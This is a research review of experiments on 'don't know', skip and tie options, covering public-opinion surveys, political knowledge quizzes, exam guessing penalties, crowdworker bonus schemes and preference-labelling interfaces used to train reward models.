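In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used this method extensively in the 1970s. In one of their experiments, part of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, interviewers asked whether local courts dealt "too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". They also asked some respondents whether they felt they didn't have enough information about the courts to say. *Replication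 of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares the 1974 results with a repeat in 1982.

| Year and version | "Don't know" | "Not harshly enough", among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974, without the option | 6.8% | 84% |
| 1974, with the option | 29.0% | 85% |
| 1982, without the option | 3.8% | 90% |
| 1982, with the option | 14.4% | 89% |

The don't-know option attracted an extra 22% of respondents in 1974 and 11% in 1982, but the balance of opinion among the rest hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with random guessing. If all the extra people in 1974 had guessed at random when they weren't offered the option, only about 77% of the answers in that version would have been "not harshly enough", instead of 84%. They may have had the same opinions as everyone else, or they may have had no opinion and repeated a common complaint about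 the courts. Either way, the balance would look much the same.

The 1974 increase was typical. According to Smith, offering an explicit "don't know" option in Schuman and Presser's experiments usually raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. When the General Social Survey asked people in 1978 to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, offering the option raised the share from 4.7% to 22.4%. Schuman and Presser called people whose answer depended on whether the option was offered "floaters" and said they understood little about them.

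### Opinions on things that do not exist

Many people give opinions on subjects they know little about. Smith cites a 1956 study of Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which between 14% and 47% of people who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. However, a person can have an opinion without knowing the relevant facts. So researchers began asking about laws and organizations they had invented, because nobody could have a real opinion on those.

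Schuman and Presser asked about two real bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, so obscure that hardly anyone had heard of them. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. Nearly two-thirds of those with an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act supported it, whereas random answers would have split evenly. Some respondents wondered aloud what the bill might be. Schuman and Presser concluded that people were guessing its meaning from its name and then answering sincerely. Andersen and colleagues point out that the uneven split could have other explanations, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer proposes.

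In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) used a split-ballot experiment to ask people about three invented public issues. They concluded that people gave opinions largely because of pressure from the interview, through how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" answers. In an earlier experiment by Bishop and others, an explicit don't-know option reduced the share of people giving opinions on invented issues from about 30% to 10%.

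Andersen and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment online, where there is no interviewer to impress. In 2019, they asked 1,288 people in Germany whether they had a mostly positive or mostly negative opinion of 14 organizations, six of which the researchers had made up. Half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", although nobody told them this.

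| Invented organization | Gave an opinion without the option | Gave an opinion with the option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 40% | 8% |

Offering a don't-know option lowered the chance of an invented opinion by 35 to 39 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, but almost two-thirds of people still gave an opinion on the Environmental Court. The names mattered too, since "Environmental Court" suggests a purpose that people can approve of and "Herbert Schmaar Foundation" does not.

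Respondents who gave opinions on the invented organizations also tended to do so quickly. Respondents took about three seconds per question on average, and those who took a second longer than others were 3 to 4 points less likely to give an opinion. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people react to a cue in the name without much thought, which is a form of satisficing. But speed is an imperfect sign of low effort, because people may also need longer to decide they have never heard of something.

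If Andersen and colleagues are right, satisficing doesn't always lead to abstention. People who want to save effort do whatever is easiest, and on a form with only "positive" and "negative" that may be clicking one of them. A don't-know option can therefore reduce effort-saving guesses while encouraging people to abstain to save effort.

### Nine experiments that favoured leaving the option out

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared the two explanations using nine experiments from three household surveys from around 1990. Offering a no-opinion option led more people to say they had no opinion, which left fewer answers to analyse.

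If the people who chose the don't-know option would otherwise have answered at random, offering it should have made the remaining answers more consistent when interviewers repeated a question later. Krosnick and colleagues found no significant gain in consistency. They also varied the content of a question, assuming that a meaningful change would affect real opinions more than random answers. Leaving out the option didn't make the answers less responsive to the change.

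A study may fail to find a difference because it is too small, so the researchers simulated the effect of random answers on consistency. They took the group offered a no-opinion option and replaced each no-opinion response with a random answer. For example, suppose 80 out of 100 people have opinions, and their answers correlate at 0.7 between two interviews, while the other 20 answer at random each time. If both groups' answers have the same average and spread, the correlation for all 100 people is about 0.56. The real answers of people not offered the option showed no such drop, so most of the extra answers they gave were probably not random. This test is most informative on questions where many people choose the option, because a few random answers have little effect on the correlation.

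In two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, McClendon and Alwin (1993, *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*) likewise found no gain in reliability from questions that gave people a chance to say they had no opinion. But answers can be consistent without reflecting an opinion about the subject, as when someone agrees with every statement or a rater always prefers the longer answer.

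Krosnick and colleagues also found that people with less education and people who put little effort into the interview chose the don't-know option more often. It was also chosen more often when people answered by secret ballot instead of speaking to the interviewer, and when a question came late in the survey. These results fit satisficing theory, in which education is a measure of ability, and tiredness and secrecy lower motivation.

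Most of these findings also fit the view that people who choose a don't-know option have no opinion. Less educated people tend to know less about policy, and people without an opinion have little reason to make an effort. A secret ballot makes it less embarrassing to admit ignorance. The effect of late placement is better evidence for satisficing, since people don't lose their opinions during an interview, but it could also be explained by the later questions being harder, if they were.

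Krosnick and colleagues concluded that a no-opinion option may not improve the data and may cause researchers to miss some real opinions. Many survey organizations followed this advice and left the option out.

### Testing the option online

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the advice on an online panel in late 2022. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw "don't know" below those choices. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip questions. After giving an opinion, respondents said how sure they were of it, and the survey ended with five factual questions about politics.

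People who weren't offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. People who were offered it chose "don't know" or skipped on 2,868 of 19,240, or about 15%. Letting people skip was therefore almost useless for identifying those without an opinion. It worked better for Andersen and colleagues, whose respondents skipped between 15% and 61% of the questions about each invented organization. How well a skip button like the one on the InstructGPT form works may depend heavily on the subject and on instructions that encourage people to use it.

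Respondents chose "don't know" most often on the estate tax (38.5%), followed by the capital gains tax (20%). On the other issues, the share was between about 6% and 13%. People who got at most one of the five factual questions right abstained 22.5% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those who got four or five right. One respondent who had said "don't know" about the estate tax saw the question again later in the survey without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

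Offering a "don't know" option also changed which policies had majority support. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when the option was missing, but when it was offered, more people chose "don't know" than chose either side. Across the eight issues, average support for the more popular side fell from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, mainly because many people no longer took a side.

When "don't know" was offered, those who still gave an opinion were more confident, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. The increase was largest on the estate tax, where confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.39 on a four-point scale. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as support for the non-attitudes view, because they think satisficing theory doesn't predict it. But satisficing could also raise average confidence. People with vague opinions would have to work harder to answer and are also likely to be less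 sure, so if they chose "don't know" to save effort, the average confidence of the others would rise.

### Predictions about the balance of opinion

Elkjær and Wlezien's main prediction was that offering a don't-know option would move the balance of opinion away from 50–50 by removing random answers. Across all eight issues, the average shift was 1 percentage point in the predicted direction, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12; chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 12% of the time). Only support for COVID vaccine mandates moved significantly, by 3 points (p = 0.04). With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one falling below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck is about one in three. On both tax questions, opinion moved slightly in the direction opposite to the prediction.

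They also estimate that 37% of the people who would have chosen "don't know" answered at random when the option was missing, while the rest had a preference. To simplify the calculation, suppose 68% of people with opinions support a policy, and 15% of all respondents would choose "don't know" if they could. If that 15% all answered at random instead, total support would be 65.3%, a drop of 2.7 points. The actual drop was about 1 point, or 37% of that.

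This assumes that people who abstain to save effort have the same preferences on average as those who answer. The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on a shift that may be due to chance. In the simplified calculation, the data are compatible with a share of random answers anywhere from zero to more than 80%. Elkjær and Wlezien's own estimates range from 4% among the best-informed respondents to 73% among the least informed.

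The prediction did better among people who had answered no more than one factual question correctly. They made up 18% of the sample.

| Issue | Shift away from 50–50 among the least informed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |
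| Capital gains tax, border security, COVID vaccine mandates | None in the expected direction | — |

The shifts were significant on three of the eight issues. On the five issues with a shift in the expected direction, offering a don't-know option made almost no difference to the best-informed respondents. On abortion and infrastructure, it reversed which of the two groups was more supportive. A researcher comparing the groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the survey offered the option.

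Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that the option matters mainly on obscure issues, but their results support this only in part. The estate tax fits, since it had both the most abstentions and the largest shift. The capital gains tax had the second most abstentions but no shift in the expected direction. Abortion had a large shift, although 98% of the people who gave an opinion on it felt fairly or extremely sure. (The question was about *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court ruling, which some of the least informed respondents may not have recognized.)

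### Middle answers and follow-up prompts

The questions in that experiment had only two sides. On a scale, people without an opinion often pick an answer near the middle, as the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found in online experiments in the United States and Australia. Pew asked Americans to rate their confidence in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and gave half of them the option of answering that they had never heard of him.

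Offering a don't-know option reduced the share with "some confidence" in Modi by 14 points, from 34%, and the share with "not too much confidence" by 17 points, from 42%. The shares with "a lot" of confidence or "none at all" hardly changed. The share of Australians who rated Chinese universities as average fell from 47% to 33% when they could answer "not sure". A middle answer can therefore mean either a moderate opinion or no opinion, and researchers can't tell which without a don't-know option. Pew now leans towards including one in its online international surveys.

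Surveys can also ask people who try to skip a question to reconsider. *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* (Ghassim, 2025) tested this with 32,319 people in ten countries. When people in the treatment group tried to move on without answering, a pop-up message asked them to respond, but they could still decline. The message did not appear if they chose "don't know", because Ghassim reasoned that offering this option signals that it is an acceptable answer.

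On four of the six questions, the message reduced non-answers by about a fifth. Among people who had no don't-know option, it reduced them by 10% to 47%, depending on the question. Ghassim could check answer quality on only one question, which asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The share of correct answers didn't change significantly, and Ghassim concludes that the message didn't harm data quality.

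This is weak evidence about the extra answers, because the message produced fewer than one per 100 respondents. Even if every extra answer had been a wrong guess, the overall share of correct answers would have fallen by less than a percentage point. The experiment also can't show whether people who answered an opinion question after the message had an opinion or just wanted to move on.

Elkjær and Wlezien recommend asking online respondents a follow-up question about how sure they are, because so few of them skip questions. Researchers can then keep the answers of people with weak opinions and decide later how much weight to give those answers. People with no opinion still have to pick a side first, unless the form also has a don't-know option.

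### When the option improves the data

Whether a don't-know option improves the data depends partly on how researchers measure quality. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, the option raised the confidence of those who answered but reduced the number of answers. Each row below therefore lists the quality measure used.

| Conditions | Measure of quality | Effect of offering the option |
| --- | --- | --- |
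| Invented organizations, online (Andersen and colleagues) | Share of people giving an opinion on something that doesn't exist | Improved: 35 to 39 points lower |
| Eight policy issues, online (Elkjær and Wlezien) | Confidence of those who gave an opinion | Improved, especially on the estate tax |
| Least informed respondents on the estate tax, abortion and infrastructure (Elkjær and Wlezien) | Distance of the balance of opinion from 50–50 | Probably improved, if the shift reflects fewer random answers |
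| All respondents, average of eight issues (Elkjær and Wlezien) | Distance of the balance of opinion from 50–50 | No significant change |
| Treatment of criminals by the courts, 1974 and 1982 (Schuman and Scott) | Balance of opinion among those who answered | No significant change |
| Household surveys from around 1990 (Krosnick and colleagues) | Consistency of answers over time | No significant change |
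| Telephone surveys in Ohio (McClendon and Alwin) | Reliability of answers | No gain |
| Questions late in a survey, or respondents making little effort (Krosnick and colleagues) | Number of real opinions recorded | Probably degraded, if people with opinions chose the option |
| Eight policy issues, online (Elkjær and Wlezien) | Number of answers available for analysis | Degraded: about 15% fewer |

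## Knowledge tests, exams and paid tasks: experiments that give credit for not answering

Factual questions allow a better test of "don't know" answers than opinion questions do, because nobody can check whether a person who says "don't know" about the estate tax really lacks an opinion on it. With factual questions, researchers can press people who abstain to answer anyway and see how often they are right. They can also attach points or money to each response and see who abstains when doing so earns them a reward.

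### Whether "don't know" hides knowledge

Political scientists often measure political knowledge by counting correct answers on a short quiz. Jeffery Mondak argued in several articles that this method underestimates public knowledge when the quiz offers a don't-know option. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, Mondak (2000) objected to treating "don't know" and wrong answers as the same lack of knowledge. Scores also depend on how readily people guess. If two people each know four of the answers on a ten-question quiz with four choices per question, one who says "don't know" to the other six scores 4, while one who guesses scores 5.5 on average. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without an explicit don't-know option, following the practice in educational testing.

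Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested whether people who choose "don't know" have knowledge they don't report. They offered that option and then asked the people who chose it for their best guess. These guesses were statistically no better than chance.

Results must be compared with chance, because removing the don't-know option raises the number of correct answers even when it uncovers no knowledge. If 100 people who know nothing guess on a question with four choices, about 25 will be right. If 40 of another 100 people were right, that would suggest about 20 knew the answer and 80 guessed, because 20 plus a quarter of 80 is 40. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know".

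Luskin and Bullock reached a similar conclusion in 2011. They ran a randomized experiment in live interviews and found no evidence that people who said "don't know" had hidden knowledge. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment online, encouraging some respondents to guess and others to say "don't know". They drew respondents from an academic election survey (the CCES), Google Surveys and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The table shows the effect per person of encouraging guesses, using figures from Brown and Pope's supplement.

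| Platform | Change in "don't know" responses | Change in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCES | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 |

On Mechanical Turk, the gain in correct answers was almost as large as the drop in "don't know" responses, far more than blind guessing could achieve. Brown and Pope think these workers had learned from attention checks and other quality controls to avoid errors, so they said "don't know" even when they probably had the right answer. Some may also have looked up answers when urged to give one, which would produce the same pattern.

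This exception matters for human feedback because many raters work under similar controls. Brown and Pope's quiz had no penalty for errors, but if their explanation is right, the workers behaved as if it did. So even if a don't-know option works well on an ordinary survey panel, paid raters could choose it when they do have a judgment to give.

Other studies compare people who say "don't know" with people who answer. Jessee (2017) used a statistical model that relates each kind of response to a person's overall political knowledge. "Don't know" indicated less knowledge than either a correct or a wrong answer. One possible reason is that people who know a little about a topic are more willing to try a question, and sometimes get it wrong.

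A score that ranks abstentions above errors will often give more points to the person who knows less. That is a flaw if the score is meant to measure knowledge, but not if it is meant to keep false answers out of the data, because a person who knows nothing and says so does less damage than one who knows a little and gets it wrong.

Abstentions also contain information about the people who do answer. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who answered it. If 5% abstain on one question and 40% on another, the people who answer the second are usually less sure of their answers. The relationship is between questions, so it doesn't identify which individuals are unsure. But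 it gives researchers a reason to count abstentions, even if they exclude them from the analysis.

### Paying people to admit ignorance

None of these quizzes rewarded people for saying "don't know". Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) did reward it in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, to find out why Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions differently. For example, supporters of a president are more likely to say that unemployment fell under that president. They may believe this, or they may know better but say it to support their side, which researchers call partisan cheerleading. Or they may not know and guess whatever suits their party.

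Bullock and colleagues modeled how people answer questions when they enjoy cheering for their party but can earn money for correct and "don't know" responses. In two experiments designed to test the model, small payments for both kinds of response sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The experiments also showed that Americans know little about politics but often recognize that they don't know.

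An example with invented amounts shows why one would pay for both correct answers and "don't know" responses. Suppose a question has five choices, and a respondent gets satisfaction worth 1 cent from giving the answer that flatters their party. A correct answer earns 10 cents and "don't know" earns 4.

| Respondent | No payment | Payment for correct answers only | Payment for correct answers and "don't know" |
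| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the right answer, which embarrasses their party | Flattering answer (worth 1 cent, against 0) | Right answer (10 cents, against 1) | Right answer (10 cents, against 4 for "don't know") |
| Has no idea | Flattering answer (1 cent, against 0) | Flattering answer (3 cents, against 2 for any other guess) | "Don't know" (4 cents, against 3 for the flattering answer) |

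Paying for correct answers stops informed respondents from cheerleading. Uninformed respondents have a 20% chance of being right whichever answer they choose, so only the payment for "don't know" gives them a reason to drop the answer they like.

This directly tests an abstention reward, since the payment for "don't know" lies between those for wrong and correct answers. In the example, the threshold formula gives 40%, but the satisfaction of a flattering answer lowers the threshold to 30% for that answer. Multiplying both payments by ten would raise it to 39%. By the same arithmetic, small rewards may not outweigh a rater's taste for confident prose, but larger ones would.

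However, researchers can't tell from the size of the partisan gap whether the reward for "don't know" is too large. If "don't know" paid 9.5 cents and a correct answer paid 10, nearly everyone would abstain, and both the gap and most of the correct answers would disappear. To choose the right amount, researchers also need to count how many people stop giving answers they know.

### Penalties for guessing in exams

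Exam boards have more experience with this kind of scoring, because many have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. On a question with five choices, a deduction of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{5} - \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.$$

With $k$ choices, deducting $1/(k-1)$ points for a wrong answer gives blind guessing the same expected score as leaving a blank, and the confidence threshold for answering is $1/k$. The most likely choice always has at least a $1/k$ chance of being right, so answering never has a lower expected score than leaving a blank. A student who can rule out even one choice has a higher expected score if they answer. Students who leave many blanks either dislike risk or underestimate what they know.

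For *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2018) worked with the organizers of a maths contest in Madrid to change the scoring for about 10,000 tests taken by students aged 10 to 17. Each test had 25 questions with five choices, and a correct answer always earned 5 points. On the first 13 questions, blanks and errors both earned 0. On the last 12, errors still earned 0 but a blank earned 1 point, exactly the expected score from a random guess. Answering therefore raised a student's expected score only if their chance of being right was above 20%.

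Participants left an average of 0.65 questions blank in the first part and 4.82 in the second, where each blank earned 1 point. Some of these blanks did not lower a student's expected score, because a student who had run out of time would also have earned 1 point on average from a blind guess. This may have happened often, since the rewarded questions came last. But a student who could rule out two of the five choices would earn 1.67 points on average by guessing among the other three, and so gave up an average of 0.67 points for certainty by leaving the question blank.

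The reward also affected girls and boys differently. In the second part, girls left 5.40 questions blank and boys 4.51. Girls had left more blanks in the first part too, but the reward widened the difference by 0.14 standard deviations and moved girls down about ten places in the ranking. The effect was strongest among students who were good at maths and absent among 10- and 11-year-olds.

In two of the three years, Iriberri and Rey-Biel asked participants how sure they had needed to be before answering a question when a blank was worth a point. Girls gave more cautious replies, and this difference explained most of the gap between girls and boys in blanks. Differences in confidence explained less. The close match between replies and blanks is not surprising, because the question almost describes the behaviour it is meant to explain.

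In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) ran a laboratory experiment with practice questions from a college admission test in history. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

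Tests with such penalties therefore measure temperament as well as knowledge. It is less clear how much this changes the results of real exams. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied Chile's national college entry exam before and after the country removed its penalties. The change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students and in maths, social science and chemistry.

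In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone found that penalties for wrong answers did not harm women in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. They randomly varied which questions carried a penalty. Women did better than men with or without penalties, and their lead was larger on the questions with penalties. Risk aversion affected how many questions students answered but not their overall scores. Iriberri and Rey-Biel note that Funk and Perrone attribute this result to the higher average ability of the women in their sample.

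Small changes in the rules can also matter. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues studied a high-stakes professional exam that reduced the number of choices per question, so that the penalty just cancelled the gain from blind guessing. Women still answered fewer questions than men overall, but the change closed the gap among candidates who answered most of the questions.

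Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite an analysis showing that people who dislike risk will leave more blanks under a penalty for errors than under the matching reward for blanks, though the two are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average score. They conclude that a gender-neutral test should give blanks and errors the same score. That would remove bolder test-takers' advantage, but only by giving everyone a reason to guess.

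Another way to avoid the problem is to let people divide their answer among several choices according to how likely they think each one is. Women outscored men in a *Journal of Political Economy* study that did this with money at stake (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests when allowed to express uncertainty*).

Raters would probably respond to a penalty for wrong answers much as students do. Suppose two raters each have a 70% chance of identifying the better of two answers, and the penalty is set so that judging raises a rater's expected score whenever that chance is above 60%. A rater who dislikes risk may still abstain, while a bolder one judges. If this happens often, the preference data will mostly reflect the bold raters' views, even though the others know just as much.

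### Double or nothing

Paid labelling resembles an exam in which the examiners don't know most of the answers. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a way to pay crowdworkers in this situation. Crowdworkers do small online tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, and employers typically pay them for each task they complete. This gives them a reason to answer even when they are unsure.

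The payment works as follows:

1. The employer chooses a confidence threshold $T$ and a maximum bonus $M$.
2. The employer mixes $G$ test questions with known answers into the task at random, without telling the worker which they are.
3. The worker answers each question or marks "I'm not sure".
4. The bonus starts at $M \times T^G$. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies it by $1/T$, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

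Shah and Zhou give an example with a 50% threshold, three test questions and a maximum bonus of 80 cents. The bonus starts at 80 × 0.5³ = 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

| Result on the three test questions | Bonus |
| --- | --- |
| Three skipped | 10 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| At least one wrong | 0 |

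A worker with a chance $p$ of being right multiplies their expected bonus by

$$p \times \frac{1}{T} + (1-p) \times 0 = \frac{p}{T}$$

by answering, and by 1 by skipping. Answering therefore pays when $p > T$, as with any abstention reward. Suppose a worker is 90%, 70% and 40% sure of the three answers. Skipping everything earns 10 cents. Answering the first two questions earns 10 × 1.8 × 1.4 = 25.2 cents on average. Answering the third as well multiplies this by 0.8 and lowers it to about 20 cents.

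Shah and Zhou could have added up the scores instead. To keep the maximum bonus at 80 cents, a worker would earn a third of that for each correct answer, $T$ times as much for each skip and nothing for an error. The threshold would be the same, but workers who contribute nothing would earn more. The table compares the expected bonuses for three test questions with two choices each, at a threshold of 75%.

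| What the worker does | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Skips everything | 60 cents | 34 cents |
| Answers everything and is right 90% of the time | 72 cents | 58 cents |

If a worker has to look carefully at the questions to be 90% accurate, that effort earns them 12 cents more than skipping would under the additive payment, and about 25 cents more under the multiplicative one. The multiplicative payment therefore does more to discourage workers from skipping to avoid work, even though both payments have the same maximum and threshold.

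### Why a single error costs the whole bonus

Losing the whole bonus for one mistake seems harsh, but the rule follows from two requirements that Shah and Zhou set. First, the payment must give workers a strict incentive to skip a question when their confidence is below the threshold, answer when it is above, and choose the answer they think is most likely. Second, under a mild condition called "no free lunch", workers must receive only the minimum payment if every answer they give to the test questions is wrong. Shah and Zhou proved that the multiplied payment is the only one that meets both requirements.

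The proof is short for two test questions and a minimum payment of zero. A worker whose confidence is exactly $T$ must expect the same from answering as from skipping, whatever happens on the other question:

$$T \times f(\text{right}) + (1-T) \times f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}),$$

where $f$ is the payment. Suppose the worker gets the first question wrong. "No free lunch" makes the payment zero if they skip the second question, and also if they get it wrong. The equation then becomes $T \times f(\text{right}) = 0$, so they must earn nothing even if they get the second question right. Now suppose they skip the first question instead. If they then get the second wrong, "no free lunch" again makes the payment zero, so the equation gives $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$. A correct answer must therefore multiply the payment by $1/T$.

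Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can give every worker the right incentive if it pays nothing to those who skip everything. Under such a rule, a worker who was below the threshold on every question would have nothing to lose by guessing. An employer who wants honest abstentions therefore has to pay something for them, and some of that money will go to people who skip to avoid work. The employer can keep the amount small by using the multiplied payment. Among all payments with the right incentives and the same limits on pay, it gives the least to workers who skip everything or answer at random.

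The theorem assumes that each question has exactly one right answer and that workers know their chances of being right and want to maximize their average pay. It also assumes that a worker's chances on different questions are independent, which can fail when one misunderstanding affects a whole task. Suppose a worker doesn't know how the employer wants licence plates typed, and their best guess at the format has a 40% chance of being right. Their answers will be all correct or all wrong. In the 80-cent example, answering everything would earn 80 × 0.4 = 32 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for skipping, so the worker should answer even though their chance of being right on each question is below the 50% threshold. A rater who may have misread the guidelines is in the same position.

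### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested the payment in 2013 on nine tasks, including identifying flags and dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct test answer and had no option to skip. Another 35 had an "I'm not sure" option and the multiplied bonus, and a further 35 could also say how sure they were. In all, workers completed 945 tasks.

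The instructions explained the consequences of each response in plain language. In the Golden Gate Bridge task, the version with confidence levels started with 5.9 cents.

| Response | If correct | If wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Absolutely sure" | Bonus rises by 50% | Bonus falls to zero |
| "Moderately sure" | Bonus rises by 40% | Bonus falls by half |
| "I don't know" | No change | No change |

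With these numbers, workers do best to choose "moderately sure" when they are between about 56% and 83% sure, "I don't know" below that range, and "absolutely sure" above it. The payment thus gives them a reason to report their rough confidence without having to state a probability.

Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who had to answer. The total cost was similar, and lower in most cases. Fewer errors among attempted questions could mean that workers skipped the hard ones, so Shah and Zhou also compared the labels produced by combining several workers' answers. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers and took a majority vote. The skip option and the multiplied bonus lowered the error rate in most cases, and in many cases cut it by half or more.

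The experiment changed the form and the payment together, so the improvement could have come from the "I'm not sure" option alone. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, and say they wouldn't expect workers to fully understand a new payment system after a few minutes, or expect moderate changes in the amounts to make much difference. The results are therefore weak evidence about how large the reward should be, but better evidence that a skip option with clearly explained consequences can improve labels at no extra cost.

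### Cautious and overconfident workers

Multiplying the scores makes the bonus very uncertain. The flag task had eight test questions, a starting bonus of 0.2 cents and a maximum of about 51 cents. A worker who answered every question and was right 90% of the time had a 43% chance of the full bonus and otherwise got no bonus.

The exam studies suggest that people will react to this differently, and that those who dislike risk will skip even when their confidence is somewhat above the threshold. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do tens or hundreds of tasks a day, so their earnings soon approach the average. They also show how to adjust the payment if the employer knows how workers value money. For example, if a worker values money at the square root of its amount, each correct answer would have to quadruple the bonus to keep the threshold at 50%. But no single adjustment can suit both cautious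 and bold workers.

Overconfident workers may answer when they should skip, even if the employer has set the right threshold. Suppose a worker feels 80% sure of each of the three answers in a task with a 75% threshold and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, but is right only 60% of the time. They expect about 41 cents from answering all three, compared with 34 cents from skipping them, but will earn about 17 cents on average. They might eventually learn to skip more if they do enough tasks and find out which answers were wrong. Until then, the employer gets confident wrong labels.

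Shah and Zhou simulated workers whose true accuracy varied randomly around their stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Skipping still reduced errors in the combined labels by about as much as when workers judged themselves perfectly. These random misjudgments go in both directions, so the simulation doesn't cover cases where most workers overestimate what they know.

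## Labelling experiments: letting raters say tie, skip or not sure

Shah and Zhou's workers skipped a question when they weren't sure of its answer. A rater comparing two answers from an assistant can have other reasons for not choosing one. The answers may be equally good, or both may be bad. The rater may be unable to judge them, or may not want to do the item because it is long or unpleasant.

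A rater might compare two answers to a question about a little-known person's birthday. If both amount to "I don't know", they are equally good, and the reward model should score them about the same. If they give two dates that the rater knows are wrong, both are bad, which implies that the assistant should have abstained. The Bradley–Terry model treats these two cases the same way because it uses only the difference between rewards. If the rater doesn't know the birthday, one date may be right and the other wrong, so the true difference may be large. If the rater skips the item to save effort, the skip gives no information about either answer.

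### How interfaces merge the reasons

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, gave annotators four labels: "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The fourth label covers both a firm judgment that the two answers are bad and an inability to judge them. Annotators chose "Tie" in 36.5% of 1,500 comparisons and the fourth label in 8.3%. They could see the correct answer, so most of the 8.3% were probably pairs of wrong answers, but the label doesn't show this. The researchers counted both labels as half a win for each side. Treating them alike mattered little here, because the researchers were only checking an automatic scoring method against human judgment, but it would matter more in data for training a reward model.

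*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like it when an assistant uses what it remembers about them. Participants chose from five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Anyone who couldn't decide had to choose "about the same" or say that one was better.

Image quality researchers have a similar problem when people compare two compressed versions of a photograph. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) offered a "not sure" button and separately recorded a question as skipped if nobody answered it within eight seconds. The table compares these designs with the two early interfaces for human feedback.

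| Interface | Equally good | Both bad | Cannot judge | Would rather not do the item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | "Equally good" | Same label | "Unable to compare" | No separate option |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Tie | Same label | "Skip" | "Skip" |
| Men and colleagues | "Not sure" | Same label | "Not sure" | Let the time run out |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | "About the same" | Same label | No separate option | No separate option |
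| Sun and colleagues | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | No separate option |

None of these interfaces has a separate label for each reason, but the 2017 interface does distinguish the two that matter most for training a reward model, "equally good" and "unable to compare".

### Labelling with a "don't know" option

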